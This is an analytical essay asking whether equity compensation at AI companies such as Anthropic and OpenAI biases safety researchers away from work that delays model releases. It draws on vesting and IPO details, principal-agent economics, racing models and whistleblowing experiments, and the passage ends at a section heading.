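# Do Shares and Pay Shape Which AI Safety Research Gets Done?

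## How safety researchers are paid and what the question asks

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for signs of deception, study what happens inside a model and design safeguards. Some work at universities, charities and government institutes. Many work at the companies that build the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning ownership in the company.

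Equity gives a safety researcher a conflict of interest, which is a personal stake that could sway professional judgement, whether or not it does. Most of her savings may be in one company's shares, and her results may affect whether that company can launch its next product. This would matter even without faked results if researchers drifted, over some years, towards topics that help a model reach the market and away from topics that hold it back.

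### Salary, shares and the right to sell them

A salary is paid in cash and does not change with the share price, but the value of equity does. Equity usually comes in one of two forms.

- Restricted stock consists of shares that the employee cannot keep or sell until she has met set conditions, normally a period of service.
- A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If that price is $20 and the shares reach $83, the option is worth $63 a share. If they end at $15, it is worth nothing, while a restricted share would still be worth $15.

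Employees come to own their promised shares on a schedule, a process known as vesting. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) explains that, under the usual terms, the first 25% vests only after a full year. This wait is called the "cliff", and an employee who leaves before it ends takes no shares. The remaining 75% typically vests in small instalments over the following three years.

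OpenAI cut the twelve-month wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. The stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares vested. That reasoning applies to safety staff too, since a year's wait gives a new hire a good reason to avoid conflict until it ends. But removing the wait helps only at the start. Most of the grant still vests later, and an employee who resigns, as the safety researcher Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in September 2026, forfeits any unvested shares.

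Vested shares in an unlisted company are still hard to sell because they have no public market. Companies therefore hold occasional tender offers, in which staff can sell some shares at a set price. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion this way by June 2026. OpenAI then completed another sale of about $7 billion, open to current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. *IPO前再套现* (李), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports two earlier OpenAI sales of about $1.5 billion and $6.6 billion.

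An initial public offering (IPO), a company's stock market debut, creates a public market for its shares, but insiders agree not to sell theirs for a period afterward, called a lockup. The main purpose of the lockup is to keep heavy insider selling from driving down the price.

Google DeepMind's staff, by contrast, can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer or a stock market listing, because the laboratory belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has been publicly traded since 2004. Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising, so a delay to one AI model should affect its share price less than it would affect that of a company that sells little else. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), so a DeepMind researcher with Alphabet shares also has a small indirect stake in a competitor.

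### Anthropic's debut and the size of the stakes

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and filed publicly in October. On November 18 it priced 980 million shares at $83 each. At that price the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion, and the $81.3 billion from the sale was a record for an IPO. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at $97.17 and stood at $87.64 two trading days later. On November 24 they closed at $81.91, below the offer price.

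Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days. It would run to mid-May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results for that year. The seven cofounders face a lockup of up to 365 days, or until after the third-quarter results, but some of their shares are eligible for release at around 180 days.

The lock-up has exceptions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the amended filing of November 10 allowed directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, to sell up to 316 million shares from the first trading day, with a cap of 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. Other restricted shares could become available for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, subject to further caps and conditions. Even so, many employees cannot sell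 most of their shares until spring.

The cofounders each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering itself, at the $83 offer price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That is little more than 1% of what each still holds, a stake worth over $20 billion.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) gives an estimate of $232 billion for the holdings of 5,300 employees. If that excludes the founders, the average is about $44 million. If it includes their roughly $140 billion, the average for everyone else is about $17 million. The filing's numbers fit the higher average better. If 316 million shares are a tenth of the non-founders' holdings, that group owns about 3.2 billion shares, worth about $262 billion at the offer price, though the group includes people who have left. Both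 averages overstate what a typical employee holds, because early staff received their shares when each one was cheap. A safety researcher who joined in 2026 may hold a small fraction of either figure.

Those figures are accumulated holdings. The best figures for a single year's pay come from OpenAI. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that its stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. That comes to about $6 billion, which Nusca had reported as the company's expected total for the year. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts the company's audited 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, so the stock it granted to staff was worth about 46% of revenue. TechSpot reported the same percentage as a projection, compared with 15% for Google and 6% for Facebook before they went public.

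Anthropic's spending looks similar in scale. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) put the cost at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year, though this figure and OpenAI's average may not count the same things.

### One pay package from offer to sale

Suppose a safety researcher joins a company in November 2024 on a salary of $400,000, with 96,000 restricted shares that vest over four years after a one-year cliff. The salary, the share numbers and the two early share prices in this example are made up, but the prices and dates from November 2026 onwards are Anthropic's. All sums are before tax.

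| Date | What happens | Shares | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | She accepts the offer, with shares priced at $20 | 96,000 promised | $1.92 million on paper |
| November 2025 | The cliff passes and a quarter of the grant vests; 2,000 shares a month follow | 24,000 vested | No market yet |
| March 2026 | The company arranges a sale at $50 | 8,000 sold | $400,000 in cash |
| November 19, 2026 | The company goes public; she sells a tenth of her vested shares at the closing price of $97.17 | 4,000 sold | About $389,000 in cash |
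| November 24, 2026 | The price closes at $81.91 | 36,000 locked up, 48,000 unvested | $6.88 million on paper |
| May 2027 | The lockup ends | 48,000 free to sell, 36,000 unvested | Depends on the price |

Two years in, she has received about $800,000 in salary and almost as much from selling shares, but nearly nine tenths of her original grant is still tied to the company. Its value fell by $1.28 million, more than three years of her salary, between the close on November 19 and the close on November 24, and she could do nothing about it. Waiting is risky. As Pau pointed out in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its debut, which hurt employees who held on.

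If she finds a flaw during the lockup that is serious enough to delay the next model, and the news lowers the share price by 5%, she loses about $344,000 on paper. The 5% is a guess for illustration, and most findings by a single researcher would not move the price at all. But the possible loss is large enough to make it worth asking whether shares and pay shape which safety research gets done.

### Research that slows a release and research that enables one

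Deployment-slowing research is safety research that is likely to lead the company to release a model later, with limits, or not at all. An example is a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If it can, the company has a reason to hold the model back.

Deployment-enabling research also makes a model more useful or easier to release. The standard example is training a model on human ratings of its answers, which researchers developed partly to make models do what people intend. The method also turned erratic text generators into assistants that people would pay for.

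Much safety work can either delay a launch or help it go ahead. A team that shows how users can trick a model into giving weapons advice supplies a reason for delay, and removes that reason if it then builds a filter that blocks the trick. The pathogen test can also have either effect, since a reassuring result helps clear the model for launch. Counting projects by topic will therefore miss some of the ways that shares could bias research. A shareholder's bias could affect how hard she pushes the model during the test, or where she sets the line between a pass and a fail, without changing the project's topic.

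### Three routes from pay to research

Pay can change who takes or keeps a job, which is the selection effect. A large grant of shares appeals most to people who expect the company to thrive and are comfortable with its plans, and unvested shares give people who might otherwise leave a reason to stay. Going public can weaken that incentive. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. Who leaves matters as much as how many do, because if the most worried researchers leave first, the remaining research will shift towards helping releases, even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

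The incentive effect is a change in what a given person chooses to study or report. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that the financial stakes at Anthropic could influence how its staff approach safety and risk. As an example of a hard decision, he described whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. But a researcher with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose her job, and may speak more freely than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings. So the shares she has already sold and the shares she still holds could affect her in opposite ways.

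Employer direction covers the decisions a company makes regardless of what its staff own, such as which projects get people and computing power and which results it publishes. Part of Tallarita's argument falls under employer direction. He expects safety decisions that hurt profits to affect the share price, leading private investors to press the company. That pressure would exist even if every safety researcher received only a salary.

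Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the debut that the company would not give way to business or political pressure and would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. That promise concerns how the company directs its researchers, and it gives little indication of what an individual researcher with a large holding will choose to study.

Anthropic's structure suggests that its founders took the problem of personal stakes seriously, at least for the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its trustees as "financially disinterested". The researchers whose findings would reach that board do have a financial stake in the share price. Tallarita also sees a way for owners to override the trust, since all seven cofounders and a majority of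 voting shareholders could together dissolve it. Founders and employees could in principle ally against the trustees in a dispute over a release. Ownership would then affect a safety decision through votes, without changing anyone's research.

### Why the effects are hard to separate, and what would separate them

Nearly everyone who holds these shares as pay also works for the company that issued them. If company researchers publish less deployment-slowing work than university researchers, the shares could explain the gap, but so could the company's choice of projects, its rules on publication, or the kind of person who prefers a company to a university.

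Comparing people inside one company is not much better. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and early employees tend to hold the most valuable shares. A simple comparison might well find that the employees with the largest holdings care most about safety, but it would not show how owning shares affects people.

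A few people are exceptions to this pattern. Former employees may still hold vested shares even though they no longer take orders from the company. Fortune reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, owns no equity in it, but one chief executive is too few to generalize from, and he has many other reasons to want the company to succeed.

The ideal test would take similar safety researchers in the same job at the same company and randomly assign them to receive part of their pay in either cash or shares of equal value. Both groups would have the same managers, computing budgets and publication rules. Outside reviewers who did not know how anyone was paid would then judge the projects the researchers proposed, how thoroughly they tested, and how quickly and plainly they reported bad news.

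The lottery measures different effects depending on when it is held. If the company draws lots after people have accepted the job, it isolates the incentive effect, at least until some of them quit. If it draws lots to decide which offer each candidate gets, the result would also include selection, because some candidates would accept cash and refuse shares, or the reverse. A company that did both could estimate each effect.

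No AI company appears to have run such a trial. The practical obstacles are considerable:

- Numbers. To detect a fall in the share of deployment-slowing projects from 40% to 30%, with one project per person and the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 350 researchers in each group. That is probably more than any one company's safety staff could supply.
- Wealth. If the share price triples during the trial, the group with shares also becomes much richer, and the trial would mix the effect of owning shares with the effect of being rich.
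- Fairness. Colleagues talk about pay, and those who drew cash before a boom would be angry about it.
- Leakage. In a listed company the cash group could simply buy the shares, unless its members agreed not to.

Changes in pay rules offer a rougher substitute. OpenAI removed the cliff in December 2025, so people hired shortly before and after then faced different terms in their first months. Anthropic's lockup will release shares on dates unrelated to any researcher's current project, so one could compare the same people's work before and after they can sell. Both comparisons have weaknesses. Staff know the lockup terms in advance, and a research project can outlast the whole lockup. About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a programme for donating shares, which makes it less clear who gains when the price rises.

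## What economic theory predicts about shares and the choice of research

Staff who judge whether a model is safe to release lose money if releases stop, which is the worry behind Scholl's *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024). But if they hold shares, they also lose money when a dangerous release ruins the company. Which loss is larger depends on a few quantities that can be combined in a short formula.

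### What one project does to the holder's wealth

Take a researcher with shares worth s who could start a piece of deployment-slowing research. There is a chance π that her work decides whether the company delays the release. A delay costs the company a fraction d of its value, because revenue arrives later and some customers go to a rival. But there is also a chance q that the delay averts an accident, which would have destroyed a fraction D of the company's value. Finishing the work changes her expected wealth by

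s × π × (q × D − d)

Suppose she holds $5 million in shares and her work has a 10% chance of deciding the release (π = 0.1). An accident would halve the company's value (D = 0.5), and a delay would cost 4% of it (d = 0.04). If the chance of averting an accident (q) is 2%, she expects to lose $15,000 by finishing the project. If it is 10%, she expects to gain $5,000. Her shares discourage the work when q is below d/D, which is 8% here, and encourage it when q is higher. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of π or q for a real safety project.

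The size of her stake doesn't affect the break-even point, only the strength of the incentive on either side of it. At q = 2%, the same researcher would lose $150 if she held $50,000 in shares, which few people would notice. If she held $5 million, she would lose $15,000, which is still only 0.3% of her holding. If money shifts her research, it probably does so through many small choices in the same direction.

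Suppose she could instead build a filter that really does remove the danger, with the same 10% chance of sparing the company a delay of the same length. That would be worth $20,000 to her. At q = 10% her shares also reward the deployment-slowing project, but only a quarter as much. The slowing project pays better only when q is above 16%. Shares could therefore draw people towards deployment-enabling research even when they don't discourage deployment-slowing research.

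Risk aversion gives an employee with most of her savings in one company a reason to be cautious, because losing half of those savings hurts her more than in proportion to the dollars lost. If all her wealth is in the shares and each halving of it hurts her equally, the break-even chance falls from 8% to about 6%. An outside investor who holds a few of the same shares among hundreds of others has no such reason to be cautious.

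### Harm to outsiders, early sales and options

D includes only what an accident costs the company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers can punish the company to some extent by taking their business elsewhere. Third parties mostly have to sue, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when its assets fall short of the damage it could do. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, notes that for firms with large assets this limit matters mainly in catastrophes.

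Suppose an accident would destroy 10% of the company's value but do outsiders ten times as much damage as the whole company is worth. The shareholder now breaks even on a delay at q = 40%. If we also count outsiders' losses, but ignore what users lose by waiting, a delay is worthwhile from about q = 0.4%. When q is between those two figures, a delay benefits the world but costs the shareholder money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

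Harms that come later matter even less to her if she can sell her shares early. The share price can fall on the day the company announces a delay, while an accident might come years after a launch. If only a quarter of the danger falls before she sells, she should count only a quarter of q, and her break-even chance rises from 8% to 32%. This assumes that buyers don't know about the danger. If they did, they would pay less for the shares, and she would bear the loss after all. A long vesting schedule has the opposite effect, because it makes her hold the shares until she sees how the launch turns out.

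Stock options change the calculation again because their value can't fall below zero. The table compares one share with three options when the share price is $83, assuming the holder must exercise each option immediately.

| Holding | Loss if a delay lowers the price by 4% | Loss if an accident halves the price | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $3.32 | $41.50 | 8% |
| Option to buy at $20 | $3.32 | $41.50 | 8% |
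| Option to buy at $60 | $3.32 | $23.00 | 14% |
| Option to buy at $80 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 100% |

Early employees, whose options let them buy shares at a very low price, are in much the same position as shareholders. An employee whose option is barely worth using loses its whole value in a short delay and can lose no more in a disaster, so she never has a financial reason to wait. This difference from shareholders is smaller when the option has years left to run, because the share price could recover.

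### Rivals and the cost of waiting

The fraction d depends heavily on competition. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three, and a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main example, the racing laboratories take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on research speed, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

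Those outcomes differ because each laboratory counts only its own share of the damage that its speed could do, and because it fears losing the prize. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove these causes. That figure deserves little weight because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to go that fast. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap.

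The mechanism is more useful than the numbers. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does. d is then high because the rivals may win the prize, and q is low because one of them may still cause the catastrophe. A rule that binds every laboratory lowers d and raises q. An employee with shares therefore has a financial reason to oppose a delay by her own company, but she has much less reason to oppose the same delay across the whole industry and might even gain from it.

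AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that people can have an incentive to deploy an AI system they know adds to the risk of human extinction, because the benefits of deploying it can be much larger than what they personally lose by adding to that risk. It argues that this can be true even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future.

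### Paying for the part of a job that shows

Besides choosing between projects, the researcher decides how to spend her hours within a project, and her employer can see the results of some hours much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how employers should pay for such work. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

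Their starkest result concerns a building contractor with two tasks. The customer can measure one of them, such as finishing on time, but not the other, such as attention to detail. A job with no attention to detail is worthless to the customer. The contractor is content to work a normal number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them. The argument then runs as follows:

- With a fixed wage, he works his normal hours and splits them however the customer asks.
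- With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on detail. He moves all his time to speed, and the job becomes worthless.
- With a penalty for speed, he stops working on it altogether, which is also worse than the fixed wage.

So the best contract is a flat wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and would respond eagerly to a bonus.

A safety tester's measurable task might be finishing a set of tests before launch day, while her unmeasurable task is looking hard for flaws nobody has thought of. A share price can respond within hours to a launch or a sales figure, but it can hardly respond to an accident she prevented, because there was nothing for anyone to see. If pay in shares works like a bonus for the visible part of her job, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result predicts that she will finish the tests on time but find too few flaws.

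The effect on safety research may be milder for two reasons. First, the contractor moves all his time because he has no preference between the tasks, whereas many safety researchers care a great deal about the part that nobody measures. Second, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus for one task does less harm, and can even help, when work on that task makes the other easier. For example, building a filter may well teach a researcher where to look for the next flaw.

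The other reason is that shares are a very weak bonus. A $5 million holding in a company worth $1.5 trillion is about 0.0003% of it. If the researcher's extra effort adds $1 million to the company's value, her shares rise by about $3. A promotion or a $20,000 bonus for meeting the launch date would affect how she spends her week much more, and staff paid entirely in cash can receive both. The result is therefore a better argument against tying testers' bonuses to launches than against giving them shares. Shares matter more for the rare finding that could substantially change the company's value.

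Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how to divide tasks into jobs. In their model, an employer should give the hard-to-measure tasks to one person and the easy-to-measure ones to another, with weaker incentives for the first person. By that logic, different people should test a model and ship it, and the testers' pay should depend less on results.

### Freedom in universities and direction in companies

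Company and university research can differ even if no one holds shares. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, assumed that scientists like choosing their own approach, and that universities can commit to letting them but companies can't. A manager may promise freedom when hiring, but once the work starts she will want the profitable approach.

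In their model, a product takes several stages of research and is worth V if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that does not help develop the product. She prefers the practical approach with probability α. Having to follow the approach she likes less is as bad for her as losing z in money.

A university pays her a basic wage, R, and lets her choose her approach. At the last stage, its expected payoff is α × p × V − R. A company always makes her take the practical approach, so she asks for higher pay to cover the chance that she will dislike it. The company's expected payoff is p × V − R − (1 − α) × z. The company therefore does better than the university whenever p × V is greater than z, which means the expected prize is worth more than the scientist's freedom.

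At earlier stages, the value of reaching the next stage replaces V, and the earlier the stage, the smaller that value is. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a $10 billion drug that needs ten stages. At the last stage, $10 billion is so much more than anyone's salary that directing every scientist is worth the higher salary. At the first stage, if the other nine have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, success is worth about $10 million. The difference between a $100,000 academic salary and a $200,000 company salary then matters a lot. Stern found that biologists accepted lower pay for more freedom, which gives some support to the assumption behind that wage gap.

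The model also covers ideas that can lead to two different projects. One project may be two stages from a product, and the other five stages away but more valuable in the end. The longer project can be a losing investment at company wages even when it would be worthwhile at university wages. The company then puts all its scientists on the shorter project, while at a university some would have chosen the longer one.

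Much basic safety research resembles that neglected project. A method for identifying an AI model's goals may be years from any product, and a company could ignore it even if no one wanted to hide bad news. Pre-release tests come at the last stage and directly affect a launch, so the economic model gives no reason to expect companies to neglect them. It does suggest that managers will take a close interest in how staff carry them out. In an extension where managers must put in effort to learn enough to give orders, they put in more as the payoff gets closer.

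Employer direction and shares should therefore often push research the same way, since managers and shareholders both want the company to be worth more. The company's stake is far larger than any researcher's. At q = 2%, the project with an expected cost of $15,000 to the researcher has an expected cost of $4.5 billion to a company worth $1.5 trillion. A manager who foresees this cost has a strong reason to intervene, however many shares the researcher owns. Shares can change research only where she has discretion, such as over which odd result to follow up or when to stop looking.

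Selection could add to the gap. Aghion and colleagues point out that some scientists may refuse company work at any wage, so company research never reflects their tastes. Shares can also appeal much more to optimists than to pessimists. A candidate who thinks there is a 30% chance that the company will collapse should value a $1 million grant at about $700,000, while one who sees no such risk should value it at the full $1 million.

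### The case that shares favour safety

A researcher paid only a salary loses little when a launch goes wrong, unless she loses her job. If she holds $5 million in shares, an accident that halves the company's value loses her $2.5 million. That potential loss gives her a personal reason to argue with a manager whose bonus depends on launching this quarter. Colleagues may also take her more seriously when her own money is at risk.

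Holmstrom and Milgrom make a version of this argument. They compare employees, who use equipment that belongs to someone else, with contractors, who own theirs. Because a contractor bears any gain or loss in the equipment's value, he looks after it without anyone having to measure his care. They also warn that an owner might be too careful with the equipment and produce too little. A company's reputation is also an asset that is hard to measure, and shares give staff a small part of it.

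Customer trust makes that asset valuable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that rents a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies suffer when the language model gives bad legal advice or insults someone, so they will pay more for a safer one. The provider therefore profits from safety work even though, in the basic version of the analysis, it is not liable for accidents and its own reputation doesn't suffer. It may still invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. The paper covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

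A damaged reputation can cost a company far more than legal penalties do. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied companies that had misled investors about their finances. They measured the loss of reputation as the fall in a company's value, minus legal penalties and the correction of the inflated accounts. This loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. A listed AI company that hid a serious flaw from investors might suffer a similar loss, which would make D large and give shareholders good reason to want the flaw reported early.

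Some dangers threaten the company's existence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to improve its AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety makes this restraint easier to sustain, so safety research can be worth money to both firms' owners.

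Testing also lets a company delay a model only if it finds a flaw, an advantage that the simple formula leaves out. Suppose one model in twenty has a flaw that would cause an accident 40% of the time, and the other nineteen are safe. The average danger is 2%, the same as in the example where the researcher lost $15,000. But if a quick and reliable test identifies the flawed model and the company delays only that one, the researcher gains $4,000 on average, so a shareholder should want to know about grave flaws.

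This is a good argument for some safety research, but it is weakest where outsiders bear the harm. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies caught breaking environmental law lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, so customers and investors added little punishment of their own. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, extended it to newer data and again found no significant loss of reputation on average. If AI accidents follow the same pattern, harm to outsiders will enter D mostly to the extent that courts and regulators make the company pay for it.

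Owners also cannot always act on a shared interest in survival. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is permanent and each firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If trust is low enough and firms learn late that a rival has stopped, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though the owners would lose everything.

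The benefit of testing also depends on who decides what to do with the results. Suppose the company has promised the public to hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of a serious accident. A test that finds a 4% chance then forces a delay that costs the researcher $10,000, because her break-even point is 8%. Her shares give her a reason to find flaws that put the chance above 8% and to miss those that put it between 1% and 8%. A promise that protects outsiders can therefore widen the range of findings a shareholder would rather not make.

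### Predictions that data could contradict

In these models, shares can help or harm safety research, so we would learn little from evidence that shareholders behave differently from other people. The models make more specific predictions about when and where the difference should appear.

- Shareholders should pursue flaws that threaten customers more readily than flaws that threaten outsiders. If people with large holdings treat both kinds alike, their wealth is probably not guiding them.
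- Reluctance to report bad news should grow as a chance to sell approaches and fade once the shares are gone. A researcher whose work looks the same before and after a lockup ends would count against the incentive effect.
- Bias should be strongest for findings close to the line between a pass and a fail, and weak or absent for grave ones. If shareholders also hide flaws that could sink the company, something other than the value of their shares is at work.
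- Holders of options that are barely worth using should favour quick releases more than holders of ordinary shares do.
- Staff with shares should object less to a delay that binds every company than to one that binds only their own. Equal opposition to both would suggest that they dislike delay for other reasons.
- Employer direction should produce a gap between companies and universities even where companies pay only cash. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2010), in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, predicted such a gap for research on genetically altered mice, with company scientists concentrating on late-stage projects that lead to patents. If AI companies that grant no shares published the same mix of safety research as universities do, direction would be a poor explanation and shares a better one.

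## Experiments on stock pay and willingness to report problems

Experimenters can test some of these predictions by assigning people's pay or role at random, which rules out the selection effect. If the groups then behave differently, and the gap is too large to be chance, the pay or the role caused it. But the experiments are not very realistic. Most concern accounting fraud or a lawsuit, the sums are small, and some record only what people think they would do.

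### Restricted stock, options and reports of fraud

Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared managers who held restricted stock with managers who held unrestricted stock. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report misconduct when reporting could earn a large reward, but could discourage them from reporting it without one.

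Both results make sense if managers think about when they can sell. Rose and colleagues point out that a manager with unrestricted stock can keep quiet and sell before the news lowers the price. Because a manager with restricted stock can't sell early, she bears the whole fall in price if she reports, and perhaps only a large reward makes up for it.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers rewards to people who report violations to financial regulators. A safety researcher who discovers that a model can help someone make a pathogen usually hasn't found such a violation, so she can't expect a reward. If the result carries over to her, a lockup or a long vesting schedule would make her less willing to report the finding. There was a theoretical reason to expect the opposite, since someone who can't sell her shares would still hold them if an accident happened later.

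Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft they were still revising, studied 211 people who had received stock options at work. The participants read about a department manager who learns that a more senior manager is recording ordinary expenses as assets, which inflates profits. Options make up about 80% of the department manager's yearly pay. The researchers varied two details at random:

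- Either a quarter of the options became usable the next day, or none did for four years.
- The options gave a right to buy shares at either $20 or $40, while the market price was $30. They were therefore worth either $10 each or nothing, if used at once.

Participants then rated how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was highest, at 6.04, when the options were valuable and about to vest. It was 5.80 when they were worthless and years from vesting, and roughly 5.4 in the other two groups. The gap of 0.6 between the highest and lowest averages is about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to call a result significant.

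The participants closest to a valuable sale were the most willing to report, which counts against the prediction that people become more reluctant to report as a chance to sell approaches. A plan to sell first doesn't explain this well, because people who meant to sell were neither more nor less likely to report. Among participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell on discovering the fraud, and 85% realised that this would be insider trading, the crime of trading on information that the public doesn't have.

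Scheetz and colleagues also surveyed a control group of 216 salaried employees. Their willingness to report problems averaged 5.85, against 5.69 for the option holders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that options by themselves don't silence people, contrary to what Call, Kedia and Rajgopal had inferred from company records. The comparison is weak because employees weren't randomly assigned to the groups, and 57% of the control group had held stock options at some time.

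A later study, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), found that people in listed companies tended to report problems more when their restricted stock had longer to vest, while people in private companies reported more when it had less time to vest. Anthropic went from private to listed in November 2026. Taken literally, the result implies that long vesting schedules discouraged its staff from reporting problems before the listing and encourage them to do so now. It seems more likely that vesting has no steady effect on reporting, or that the effect depends on details that the study's scenarios don't specify.

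### Rewards, approval and orders

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, used real money, though only a few dollars of it. They brought 471 students into a laboratory and divided them into small firms and members of the public. Each firm had a manager and two employees. The main part of the experiment worked as follows:

- The employees solved sums, which earned money for themselves and for a shared fund. The manager received half of the fund and each employee a quarter.
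- The manager could double the fund by solving harder problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of six members of the public.
- Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost her $2.50 and cost the manager $7. In some sessions it also earned her a $5 reward.
- In some sessions, members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported. In some, they also knew that the manager's lawbreaking cost them money.

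The table gives the percentage of employees who chose to report.

| What the public knew and could do | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its loss, could not send faces | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of its loss, could send faces | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of its loss, could not send faces | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of its loss, could send faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four rows. The hope of public approval had no effect on its own, but it seems to have helped when the public knew about the harm and employees were also paid to report. Each percentage is based on about 26 employees, so any of them, including the puzzling 21%, could be far from the true rate. Butler and colleagues offer only guesses about why the reward failed there.

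A safety researcher's situation often resembles the first two rows, because outsiders don't know about a flaw that the company hasn't announced. Without a reward, fewer than one employee in five reported under those conditions. Employees also stood to gain up to $3 each from the manager's crime, which made them a little like shareholders. But that stake was the same in every session, and they didn't lose it by reporting, so the experiment measures how rewards and approval affect people who have a stake, not how the stake itself affects them.

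Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that fines for silence, rewards and even simple commands increased reporting. A plain duty to report dangerous findings might therefore, at little cost, offset some of the incentive that shares create to stay silent. But Carrier Management (2015) described an experiment in which offering money seemed to turn reporting from a moral decision into an economic one. Taylor, one of the researchers, warned that employees who find the sum too small may then stay silent.

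Very large rewards could have a different drawback, according to a mathematical model described in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* (McCombs School of Business). In this model, a manager who discovers a safety flaw decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to regulators. If the reward for reporting is too large, the manager doesn't tell the worker, and nobody fixes the flaw.

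### Coming to believe what pays

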